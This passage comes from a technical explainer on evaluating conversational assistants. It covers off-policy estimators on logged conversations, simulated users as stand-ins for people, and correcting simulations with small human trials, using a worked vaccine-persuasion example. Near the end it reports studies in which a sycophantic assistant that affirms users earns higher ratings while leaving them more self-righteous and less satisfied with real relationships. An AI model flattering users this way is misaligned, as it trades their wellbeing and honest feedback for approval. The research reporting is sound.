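D_t = V̂(H_t) + ρ_t [D_{t+1} − Q̂(H_t, A_t)], with D_{T+1} = Y

The estimate is the average of D₁ over all logs. If the developer knows the reply probabilities and fits Q̂ on separate conversations, the estimate is unbiased even if Q̂ is poor. If the developer has to estimate the probabilities, the estimate is correct in large samples as long as either the probabilities or Q̂ is correct. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove the same property for estimates of how often people would prefer a model's single replies.

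The method still helps little in the vaccine example. Even with a perfect Q-function, the standard error for "ask, then evidence" is 0.042, the same to three decimal places as for the self-normalized estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 60 users who received evidence after a question and pushback, half of whom succeeded. The Q-function correctly predicts 0.5 for this group, but that doesn't distinguish the users who succeeded from those who didn't, so a log from the group contributes 10.18 if the user succeeded and −9.82 if not.

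Jiang and Li prove that if every history counts as a separate situation and the analyst assumes nothing else about users, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect Q-function. The Q-function's predictions reduce variance more when users' chances of success differ more with their histories.

The main advantage of the doubly robust method may be that it protects against a wrong regression. In *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks*, Poulos (2026) compared it with predictions from an ensemble of machine-learning models on simulated patients. Under a rule that adapted treatment to the patient, the doubly robust method was approximately unbiased, while the ensemble's predictions were substantially biased.

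### Weighting situations instead of histories

All these estimators multiply ratios across turns. Marginalized estimators avoid this by asking how often each policy reaches a certain kind of situation, or state. With S_t for the state at turn t and d_t^π(s) for the probability that a conversation with π is in state s at that turn, the weight is

[d_t^π(S_t) / d_t^μ(S_t)] × [π(A_t | S_t) / μ(A_t | S_t)]

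*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the possible gain with positions arranged in a circle. One policy usually moves clockwise and the other counterclockwise. Over many steps, their paths differ greatly, so the product of ratios varies enormously. But in the long run both policies visit every position equally often, so the ratio for the current move is enough.

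Their method is for processes that continue indefinitely. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) adapts the idea to processes of fixed length by estimating the state probabilities one turn at a time. If the ratios stay within fixed limits, the paper's bound on the mean squared error grows with the cube of the number of turns, whereas the error from multiplying ratios can grow exponentially.

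This depends on the Markov condition, which requires that, given the state and the reply, the next state and the outcome don't depend on anything earlier. Using the full conversation history as the state satisfies the condition automatically, but histories rarely recur, and Xie and colleagues point out that the improvement then disappears. The analyst therefore has to choose a summary of the history and assume that it satisfies the condition.

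In the vaccine example, suppose the analyst records only whether the user engaged or pushed back. Evidence followed pushback in 260 logs, 200 after a correction and 60 after a question, with 70 successes in total. The estimated value of "ask, then evidence" becomes

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 70/260 = 0.44

The effective sample size rises from 143 to about 645, but the estimate is 0.14 too low, and the best policy now ranks below "correct, then ask why". This happens because the summary leaves out the opening, which affects how well evidence works. Adding the opening to the state for users who pushed back restores the correct estimate of 0.58 but reduces the effective sample size to about 162.

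*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines state weights with a value function to reduce the bias from errors in either one. This method can't recover information missing from the state.

### How quickly overlap shrinks

Importance weights average 1, so the effective sample size is roughly n / E_μ[W²], where E_μ[W²] is the weights' second moment. If every turn multiplies this moment by the same factor m, it reaches m^T after T turns.

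Suppose the logging assistant flips a fair coin between two kinds of reply at every turn, and the target policy always picks one of them. Each turn's ratio is then 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so m = (2² + 0²)/2 = 2. For a target that picks one kind 60% of the time, m = (1.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.04. The difference after 20 turns is huge:

| How often the target picks its preferred reply | Factor per turn | After 5 turns | After 20 turns | Logs for an effective sample of 100 at 20 turns |
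|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 32 | 1,048,576 | 105 million |
| 90% | 1.64 | 12 | 19,800 | 2 million |
| 75% | 1.25 | 3.1 | 87 | 8,700 |
| 60% | 1.04 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 220 |

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. Poulos notes that the number of possible treatment sequences grows exponentially with the number of time points, and that some sequences become extremely rare for certain patients.

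Only turns where the policies differ increase the second moment. If the old assistant chooses between two options by a fair coin flip at three turns, and the new assistant always picks one particular option at each of those turns but otherwise behaves identically, the second moment is 2³ = 8 however long the conversation is. Logs are therefore much better for evaluating a few specific changes to an assistant than for evaluating a completely different one.

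### Weighting tokens or kinds of reply

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A developer with access to both models can calculate a conversation's exact importance weight by multiplying the ratios for all its tokens. But a conversation may contain thousands of tokens. If each token multiplies the weight's second moment by 1.01, as happens when comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads 55% of the time, the second moment after 5,000 tokens is 1.01^5,000, or about 4 × 10²¹.

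Xie and colleagues note that the logarithm of a long product of ratios is approximately normally distributed. In this case, the typical weight would be about 10⁻¹¹, even though the true average is 1. Extremely rare conversations with enormous weights raise the average, and a developer with a few thousand logs will almost certainly not see any of them. The ordinary estimate will therefore usually be close to zero, and the self-normalized one will depend on a handful of logs. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in training, where small differences per token can spread the weights of long agent conversations over several orders of magnitude.

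Training methods often reduce this variance by accepting some bias. One common approach weights each token by its own ratio and ignores the ratios before it. According to *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), this corrects the choice at each point, but the histories are still those of the logging policy. The equivalent calculation in the vaccine example gives "ask, then evidence" 0.48 and "correct, then ask why" 0.49, which is the wrong order. *FlashREINFORCE* also gives a bound on the error:

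|error| ≤ 2 A_max (Σ_t ε_t)²

A_max is the largest possible advantage, and ε_t is the largest total variation distance at position t, meaning the share of probability that the two policies place on different choices. If A_max = 1 and ε_t is at most 0.02 at each of ten decisions, the error is at most 0.08. With 20 decisions and ε_t = 0.1, the bound is 8, which is uninformative for an outcome between 0 and 1.

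*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ratios up to the current token and leaves out the later ones, much as the per-decision estimator does. This corrects for differences between the two policies' histories, but the weights can still grow exponentially. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) weights each turn by the geometric mean of its token ratios, so a 100-token reply whose true weight is 20 gets a weight of 20^(1/100), or about 1.03. These weights helped keep training stable, but they would be unsuitable for estimating a policy's value because they barely distinguish the two policies.

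For evaluation, a more useful simplification is to weight kinds of reply. If x is the text of a reply and k is its kind, the exact ratio splits into two parts:

π(x | h) / μ(x | h) = [π(k | h) / μ(k | h)] × [π(x | k, h) / μ(x | k, h)]

The developer keeps the first part and drops the second. This is valid if both assistants word each kind of reply the same way after the same conversation history, or if the differences in wording don't affect what happens next. If the new assistant presents evidence more persuasively, so that it works for 60% of users instead of 50%, the true value of "ask, then evidence" is 0.64, but the estimate from the logs will still be 0.58.

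The assumption is safest when the same language model writes the replies under both policies and a separate program chooses the type of reply. It is hard to defend when the assistant being evaluated is a new model with a different style. Defining the reply types more narrowly makes the assumption more plausible but reduces overlap between the policies.

The developer also has to estimate the probability of each kind by rerunning the models. With 200 runs, this works well for a kind with a probability of 0.25. The true inverse is 4, and the estimate will typically be between 3.6 and 4.6. For a kind with a probability of 0.01, the true inverse is 100, but the estimate will typically be between 50 and 200, and about 13% of the time the kind will not appear at all.

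### Attempts to evaluate conversational systems from logs

In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) tested a method called ENIGMA, which predates today's assistants, on 24 chatbots that sold airline tickets. Twenty people each had five conversations with every chatbot. ENIGMA estimated each chatbot's score from the conversations of the other 23.

ENIGMA used marginalized weights, with the conversation so far as the state. Almost no state recurred, so it used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to estimate the weights from similar conversations. The estimates therefore depended on how well RoBERTa matched similar conversations, and the logs had to cover what the target chatbot would do. Conversations between human sellers and customers were unsuitable as logs because the sellers almost always booked the right ticket, whereas the chatbots failed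 in many ways.

The correlation between the estimated and actual scores averaged 0.96 across three measures of success. Another method, which had each chatbot talk to a simulated customer, reached 0.73. Among the better chatbots, which are harder to tell apart, the correlation was 0.89 for the first method and 0.37 for the simulated customer.

In a second test, with 29 chatbots for casual conversation, ENIGMA's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true scores. The correlation fell to 0.65 when the researchers removed the logs of chatbots similar to the one being evaluated, so the higher figure depended on having those logs. A high correlation also shows only that the estimates rise with the true scores, not that they are accurate.

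In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied weighting to a health coach built on a large language model. Seven students used the coach over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies. Ozolcer and Bae evaluated rules for two choices at each turn: whether to use a tool such as web search or code, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. Conditions were fairly favorable for weighting kinds of reply because the language model stayed the same, but the researchers had to estimate the logging probabilities with a classifier.

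Always using a tool had a higher overall score than never using one, at 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524) against 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). But users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities did worse with constant tool use, on both the objective score and satisfaction. Users with high literacy and low confidence did better on both.

The average gain is doubtful because it appears only in a combined score that weights the components differently for users with high and low literacy. On each of the two components, always using a tool scored slightly lower than never using one. The evidence about subgroups is also very limited. With seven people in four groups, at least one group has no more than one person, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for the groups. The intervals for the overall scores may be too narrow because they treat the 23 sessions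 as independent, although the sessions came from only seven people.

Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision and don't claim to estimate long-run value. Their weights adjust for the choice made at each turn but not for the history before it, so the results can't show how users would fare after a whole conversation with a coach that always used tools.

OTROPE, published in September 2026, avoids reply probabilities altogether. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, assume that people have rated an old model's replies but not a new model's. A group of small language models predicts the ratings of both. OTROPE then corrects the predictions for the new model using the errors on the old one:

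V̂(π) = average predicted rating of the new replies + Σ_i w_i × (human rating − predicted rating of old reply i)

OTROPE weights the old replies so that, taken together, they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It measures resemblance with an embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers so that similar texts are close together. The old and new replies therefore have to overlap in meaning, but not in exact wording. The method also assumes that the prediction errors change smoothly, so that similar replies have similar errors.

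In one test, the researchers estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's replies to those of other models. OTROPE's average error was 0.049, compared with 0.088 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.414 for importance weighting alone. The reply probabilities were unavailable, so the other two methods used a classifier to estimate their weights. The comparison doesn't show how they would have done with exact probabilities. With a simpler, word-based representation of the texts, the doubly robust estimator did better than OTROPE in one of four comparisons and tied with it in another.

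So far, OTROPE covers only single exchanges, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations to future work. Extending it is not straightforward because the method needs samples of what the new model would write. These are easy to generate for a fixed prompt, but in a conversation the new model's second reply depends on how a user reacts to its first, and the logs don't contain that reaction.

### Checking an estimate

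An estimate from logs should be reported with its effective sample size. However, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula rests on so many approximations that it is hard to defend even as a rough guide. One weakness is that it ignores the outcomes. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting survey data, notes that the related formula for surveys assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. The effective sample size works well in the vaccine example, where treating the logs as 143 equally weighted users gives a standard error of 0.041, compared with 0.042 from the direct calculation.

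A more serious problem is that the formula measures only how equal the observed weights are. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) explains that the formula reaches its maximum when all the weights are equal. It therefore can't show that an important kind of conversation is missing from the logs.

Suppose half of the users who push back after a question are angry, and the logging assistant never presents evidence to them. It presents evidence to the other half 50% of the time. Evidence would work for 80% of the calm users and 20% of the angry ones, so the true value of "ask, then evidence" is still 0.58. The weights are now 5 for the 160 users who engaged and 10 for the 60 calm users who saw evidence. The self-normalized estimate is

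(5 × 112 + 10 × 48) / (5 × 160 + 10 × 60) = 0.74

This is much too high, yet the effective sample size has risen from 143 to 196. The error shows in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 1,400 / 2,000 = 0.70, because the logs contain none of the angry users who would have seen evidence. This check works only if the analyst uses the correct probabilities for each history. An analyst who used 0.25 for everybody would get an average weight of 1 and miss the error.

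The largest weights need a separate check. In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), a measure related to the largest weight was still above 0.2 after 1,000 simulated walks on a grid and became negligible only after far more walks. In the original vaccine logs, the largest weight is 20 out of a total of 2,000, or 1%, so no one user determines the result. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) uses the largest weights to estimate k̂, a number that summarizes how likely even larger weights are. It warns that the effective sample size is unreliable when k̂ is above 0.5.

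Analysts often cap large weights. Ozolcer and Bae, for example, capped theirs at 50. Capping reduces the variance of the estimate but can bias it. In the original vaccine logs, a cap of 10 would change the estimate for "ask, then evidence" from 0.58 to 0.61, because the cap gives too little weight to users who pushed back. The developer should report results with several caps, or with none, to show how much the conclusion depends on the cap.

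If the logging probabilities are estimates, the developer should also check them against held-out logs. Replies with an estimated probability of 20% should occur about one time in five. Estimates for subgroups need their own effective sample sizes, since some groups could have fewer than ten even when the overall figure is 143.

The most direct way to test the method is to use it on an assistant whose value is already known. If the developer ran another version last month, the estimate from the current logs should match that version's measured result. This check also covers assumptions that can't be tested with the weights, such as whether wording matters, but it is most informative about new assistants that differ from the current one in ways similar to how last month's version did.

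### When the logs cannot answer

If the logging assistant never gave a reply that the target policy would give, the logs can only provide a range for the policy's value. In the example of the angry users, 30% of the target policy's conversations have no counterpart in the logs, and the other 70% contribute 0.52 to its value. The missing outcomes could all be failures or all be successes, so the value could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.82. Narrowing this range requires a regression or a user simulator, whose predictions for the missing outcomes can't be checked against the logs.

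Overlap can also exist but be too weak to support a decision. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If the confidence interval includes both a worthwhile improvement and a serious loss, the logs are not enough to choose between the assistants, whatever the central estimate. They are also not enough if nobody recorded the logging probabilities and the old model is no longer available to reproduce them, or if the main change is in wording that the categories don't capture.

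More logs from the same assistant help only if it sometimes gives the replies in question. Changing how the assistant chooses its replies is often more efficient than collecting more logs. If it had presented evidence after half of all pushback instead of a quarter, the same 2,000 conversations would have given "ask, then evidence" an effective sample size of 250 instead of 143.

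## Can simulated users stand in for people?

If the logs contain too few of the replies a new assistant would give, a developer can still test the assistant in conversations with a user simulator, as the TurnFlow and PALATE benchmarks described earlier do. Simulated conversations are inexpensive and don't expose anyone to a bad assistant, but their results depend on how well the simulator predicts what people would say.

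### A simulator as a model of users' reactions

Let p(r | h, a) be the probability that a real user answers reply a at history h with message r, and let q(r | h, a) be the simulator's probability of the same message. A simulation estimates

V_sim(π) = Σ_c [Π_t π(a_t | h_t) q(r_t | h_t, a_t)] Ŷ(c)

where c is a complete conversation and Ŷ(c) is the outcome that a judge or a program assigns to it. This is the G-computation formula, or g-formula, with q in place of p. Nobody can add up all possible conversations, so evaluators run a sample of them and average the outcomes.

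Medical statisticians use the same method with simulated patients. *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (2025) describes it for two treatments. The analyst fits one model that predicts a patient's intermediate result from the first treatment and another that predicts the outcome from everything before it. The analyst then draws intermediate results from the first model and averages the second model's predicted outcomes. According to *A plug-in estimator of the non-iterative conditional expectation g-formula* (2026), most earlier applications used simple regressions for these models, and analysts calculate confidence intervals by repeating the procedure on resampled patients. Those intervals include the uncertainty from fitting the models, whereas rerunning a language model that plays the user shows only how much its conversations vary.

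If the outcomes are right, the error of a simulation is exactly

V_sim(π) − V(π) = Σ_t E[Σ_r (q(r | H_t, A_t) − p(r | H_t, A_t)) V_sim(H_t, A_t, r)]

The expectation is over real conversations with π, and V_sim(H_t, A_t, r) is the simulator's average outcome from that point on. Each turn adds an error, and that error is larger when the reactions the simulator gets wrong lead to very different outcomes.

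In the vaccine example, suppose a simulator is right about everything except that its users engage too often after both openings:

| Policy | True value | Engagement 0.2 too high | Engagement 0.4 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, then evidence | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Correct, then ask why | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Ask, then evidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Ask, then ask why | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

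The best policy leads because of how it handles pushback. Overly cooperative users seldom push back, so the policy's lead over "correct, then ask why" shrinks from 0.08 to 0.04 and then to zero.

Running more simulated conversations doesn't correct the bias in the estimate. With 1,000 simulated conversations per policy, the estimated lead of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.022. With 100,000, the standard error falls to 0.002, but the estimate is still 0.04 when the true lead is 0.08.

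Small errors can also build up over a conversation. If 10% of real users lose patience at each turn and only 5% of simulated users do, then after ten turns 35% of real users are still patient, compared with 60% of simulated ones.

Training a simulator on real conversations can introduce another error. Developers often label each finished conversation and train the simulator to play a user with a given label. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) shows that this biases the simulator, because the labels depend partly on what the logging assistant did. Suppose the logging assistant used "correct, then ask why", and half of its users ended up with an accurate belief. A developer trains a simulator to play users who are "eventually convinced" or "never convinced", then assigns each label to half of the simulated users. If the new assistant answers pushback with evidence, its true success rate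 is 0.45, but the simulation will still give 0.50 if the simulated users follow their labels. The paper's remedies include controlling the simulator with facts settled before the conversation, or with instructions that change at each step.

### Returning to the same point

A simulated user can return to an earlier point in the conversation and receive a different reply, as in the SIM-VAIL experiment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the next state of a text environment, counts user simulators among these models and calls their role explicitly counterfactual. In the vaccine example, a developer could take one simulated user who has just pushed back after a question and continue the conversation 500 times by offering evidence and 500 times by asking "why?". This would estimate the difference in outcome between the two replies for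 that one history, with a standard error of 0.03.

Evaluators can also hold the assistant's first reply fixed and change the user. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 806 tasks in six domains, including health advice, coding and travel planning. Each simulated user had a private description of their needs and habits. In five domains, the researchers saved the assistant's first reply to a task and had different simulated users continue from it, so different openings can't explain differences between those conversations. Models that did well on the tasks didn't always meet the needs users expressed.

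Deng and colleagues also checked whether each simulated user stuck to its description and to the facts of the task. A simulated user could pass both checks and still react differently from a real person with the same needs.

For some questions, researchers can keep a real user's messages and change only one of them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) examines how people's messages affect an assistant's replies while they play a board game. Its simulated participants could view the board, make moves and consult the assistant, and their prompt included 14 examples of human messages. The assistant usually gave the correct answer when either people or simulated participants asked for a solution. But it was less likely to give the answer when people thought aloud, and more likely to when simulated participants did. The researchers therefore tested cause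 and effect by altering real participants' messages. This was possible because they were studying the assistant's next reply, so they didn't need to predict what the person would do afterwards.

### What a comparison requires

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on its purpose. It may succeed or fail at each of three things: writing messages that resemble people's, giving correct levels (the success rates an assistant would have with people), and giving correct differences between assistants. A comparison of assistants needs only the correct differences.

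Let b(π) = V_sim(π) − V(π) be the simulator's error for assistant π. The simulator estimates each assistant's value correctly if b(π) = 0 for every assistant, and it estimates the difference between two assistants correctly if b(π) = b(π′). In the table above, when engagement is 0.2 too high, the simulator overrates both policies that ask why by 0.08, so its estimate of the difference between them, 0.04, is correct. Ranking two assistants correctly requires only that the difference between their errors not cancel or reverse the true difference in their values.

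A simulator that correctly reproduced people's reactions to every possible reply, and the outcomes that followed, would give the correct outcome levels for each policy and the correct differences between policies. But tests of realism usually compare overall patterns in conversations with one assistant. Suppose an assistant uses each opening half of the time, and 45% of real users engage overall. If simulated users engage 45% of the time after either opening, the simulator matches this figure but shows no difference between the two policies that ask why.

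*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers justify using language models in place of participants. Some ask judges to tell simulated responses from human ones, and others ask experts whether the results look plausible. Neither check shows whether the simulated responses would change as people's would if the assistant changed.

### Do simulated users write like people?

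*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles requests from airline and retail customers. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task in separate groups. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The assistant was always GPT-5.2.

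Each simulator's overall score is the average of six measures, each scored from 0 to 100. Four cover behavior: communication style, how much information users give at a time, how they seek clarification, and how they react to errors. The other two compare simulated users with people on the assistant's success rate and the ratings users give. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

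GPT-4o's messages illustrate the gap:

| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Prompting a simulator to behave more like people may not be enough. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on what they had learned about real users. Some features of its behavior moved closer to people's, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

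The people in this study were paid to play customers, so they may have been more patient than people with real bookings at stake. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using 1,000 real conversations with chatbots in 16 domains. For their framework, realsim, they summarized what each user wanted, had seven simulators pursue the same goal with GPT-4o-mini, and compared the simulated conversations with the real ones on eight dimensions.

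Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompts wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users generally gave more positive feedback and more personal details. Their requests also differed. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or revise something, while GPT-4o-mini often produced questions about how to do it.

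Detailed personas made simulated users less like real users in the kinds of personal information they revealed. The distance between the two groups, on a scale of percentage points, was 58.0 when GPT-5.2 played a generic user and 91.5 when it played a persona written for the task.

The seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and came closest to people overall. In the goals of individual messages, it differed from real users by 9.9 points, while the others differed by 14.7 to 29.6. UserLM had an advantage because some of the real conversations came from the collection it was trained on. It also wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation, and failed to reproduce how expressions of sadness vary between domains.

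Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are. They inferred this from the messages and didn't measure how well the chatbot performed with simulated users or real people.

### Success rates with simulated users

In a study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models raised its success rate when they played the user, probably because they volunteered information and tolerated mistakes. The four models trained to imitate people lowered it, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions, not to more realistic behavior.

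Simulated users that wrote more like people didn't always produce more realistic success rates. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated users and with people. When GPT-4o simulated the users, the average gap was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people, though GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style. Qwen3-235B had the best style score in the main results, 60.8, but a larger gap of 11.7 points.

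The automatic definition of success was another problem, and even a perfect simulator would not fix it. A program checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, found an even larger error in levels with conversational search, in which users look for information over several turns. Their default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for the human-written messages in the benchmark. They ran both sets of messages through a search engine and scored the results with nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top.

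On the harder of two collections, the human messages scored only 0.016, and the simulator's scored 0.136 higher. When a human message found nothing relevant, the simulator's message found something relevant 57% of the time. A developer relying on the simulator and requiring a score of 0.05 would have approved a system that fails most people. The simulator showed no detectable bias on the easier collection.

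Prompting the simulated user to write shorter messages still gave a score 0.087 too high. Fine-tuning a small language model on the benchmark's human messages reduced the error to 0.014, which was not statistically significant. The comparison messages came from the benchmark's organizers, so the fine-tuned model may reproduce their habits better than those of ordinary users.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also asked three people to pick out the human in 30 pairs of conversations. Each person succeeded 28 to 30 times with the default simulator, but only 4 to 11 times with the fine-tuned one. Zerhoudi and colleagues take this as evidence that people couldn't tell the fine-tuned simulator from a human. But someone guessing would almost never score as low as 4 out of 30, so at least one person probably noticed a difference and mistook the simulator's style for the human one.

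### Differences between assistants

The main τ-bench study used one assistant, so it can't show whether simulators rank assistants correctly. If every assistant gained 14 points, the ranking would stay the same.

AutoSim's default simulator ranked search systems well, despite its unrealistic messages. Zerhoudi and colleagues had it judge the passages that 12 systems retrieved, then compared its ranking with one based on human judgments from NIST, the US standards institute. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66 for the 2023 collection and 0.91 for those of 2024 and 2025. The two rankings therefore put about 83% of system pairs in the same order for 2023, and about 95% for the later years. Agreement was lower among the six most similar systems, with a τ of 0.33 for 2023 and 0.87 for 2024.

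This is good evidence that a language model can judge search results, but little evidence about whether it can simulate users' reactions. The systems answered queries based on the benchmark's messages, and the rankings were just as good when the judge had no persona. The test did not include users' responses, which are needed to compare assistants that ask questions or handle complaints differently.

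*SimulatorArena* comes closer to such a comparison by checking whether assistants get similar ratings and results from simulated and real users in mathematics tutoring and document writing. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the *SimulatorArena* simulators reached a correlation of about 0.70 with human judgments when they had a profile of the user.

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (November 2026) shows that the choice of simulator can reverse a difference between assistants. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) generated 23,400 conversations in which four language models took turns as the user. They measured how often these simulated users wrote as if the assistant had a mind, for example by asking what it thinks. Some assistants had neutral instructions, and others had "prosocial" instructions to encourage the user's independence and direct the user to other people for help.

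With OSim-8B as the user, prosocial instructions lowered the share of such messages by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.7). With GPT-6.1 Sol, they raised it by 4.9 points (0.0 to 9.9). The increase is only borderline significant, but a direct test confirmed that the effect differs between user models. The average effect across all combinations of models was zero. A researcher who used only one simulator could have reported a decrease or an increase, depending on the simulator, and the average doesn't show what people would do.

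The user model also affected the overall rate far more than the assistant model did. The share of messages in which simulated users wrote as if the assistant had a mind ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% across user models, but only from 32.2% to 35.4% across assistant models. Yan and colleagues cite a parallel study with people and simulators in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more for the people than for the simulators. Simulations may therefore hide differences between assistants that would matter in practice.

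Running several simulators is a useful check because if they disagree, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since they may all share an error, such as being too cooperative.

### Correcting a simulation with a small human trial

A developer can measure a simulator's error on a small group of people and subtract it from the result of a large simulation. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots. It combines a few trials run both in reality and in simulation with many run only in simulation.

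For assistants, let X describe a person before the conversation, and let f_π(X) be the average outcome of many simulated conversations between π and a user with that description. With N descriptions from the target population and n people who actually talked to π, the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/N) Σ_j f_π(X_j) + (1/n) Σ_i [Y_i − f_π(X_i)]

The first average comes from the large simulation. The second corrects it by comparing each person's outcome with the simulator's prediction for that person. A bad simulator makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, if the people are a random sample of the target population and the developer didn't tune the simulator on those people's results.

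Suppose 60% of the users in the vaccine example trust doctors and 40% don't. These are the true success rates and the simulator's predictions:

| Policy | Trusting users: true | Trusting users: simulated | Distrustful users: true | Distrustful users: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then evidence | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct, then ask why | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The developer recruits 480 people and randomly assigns 240 to each assistant. By chance, 140 of those who get "ask, then evidence" trust doctors, compared with 150 of the others. If the results match the true rates within each group, the calculation is as follows:

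| | Ask, then evidence | Correct, then ask why | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large simulation | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| People in the trial | 137 / 240 = 0.571 | 123 / 240 = 0.513 | 0.058 |
| Simulation of the same people | 0.692 | 0.681 | 0.010 |
| Correction (people minus simulation) | −0.121 | −0.169 | 0.048 |
| Combined estimate | 0.579 | 0.501 | 0.078 |

The combined estimate is close to the true difference of 0.08. It corrects for both the simulator's upward bias and the uneven split of trusting people between the two groups.

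The gain in precision is modest. Combining the estimates reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.045 in the human trial alone to 0.039. The human trial would need about 36% more people to match that precision. Ordinary regression on people's trust in doctors would give almost the same improvement without a simulator. A simulator adds something only if it can use information that a regression can't easily handle, such as a long description of the person.

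Averaging many simulated conversations per person is essential. With only one per person, chance variation in the simulation would raise the standard error to 0.053, which is worse than using no simulator. Developers can guard against this by multiplying f in both parts of the formula by a factor between 0 and 1, using a lower factor when predictions are less accurate. At best, predictions whose correlation with people's outcomes is ρ reduce the variance by a fraction ρ². Halving the number of people needed would require a correlation of about 0.71, which is hard to reach when much of each person's outcome is due to chance.

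The doubly robust estimator from the previous section works the same way. A simulator can supply the estimator's Q-function by continuing each logged conversation many times from the point where the assistant replied. The same conditions, including overlap, apply as for any other Q-function.

A small human trial can't settle a close comparison, even when combined with simulated results. The 95% confidence interval for the combined difference runs from about 0.002 to 0.154. The trial also can't show that the simulator is wrong, because the correction of 0.048 is not much larger than its standard error of 0.039.

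Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of assistants, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. The people should try every assistant still in contention. In the example, the simulator overrated one assistant by 0.12 and the other by 0.17, and the developer can't tell from either figure how much it would overrate a third.

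## What must be fixed before two assistants are compared?

A well-randomized trial can still lead a developer to choose the wrong assistant. It may measure an outcome that matters little, lose unhappy users, or test a version that the company has replaced by the time the results arrive. Evaluators should settle these matters before the first conversation. Once they have seen the data, several choices may look reasonable, and they may be tempted to make the one that favors the assistant they expected to win.

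### Ratings now or benefits later

The easiest outcome to collect is a rating right after the conversation, but several randomized studies suggest that users can give higher ratings to an assistant that helps them less.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. One version of the model affirmed what the user had done, and the other did not. Users rated the affirming version's replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to return to it. But they felt more strongly that they had been right (by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and were less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.49 points).

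That study measured intentions after one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a fourth group had none. After each session, users of the sycophantic version felt better understood and found the conversation more helpful. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

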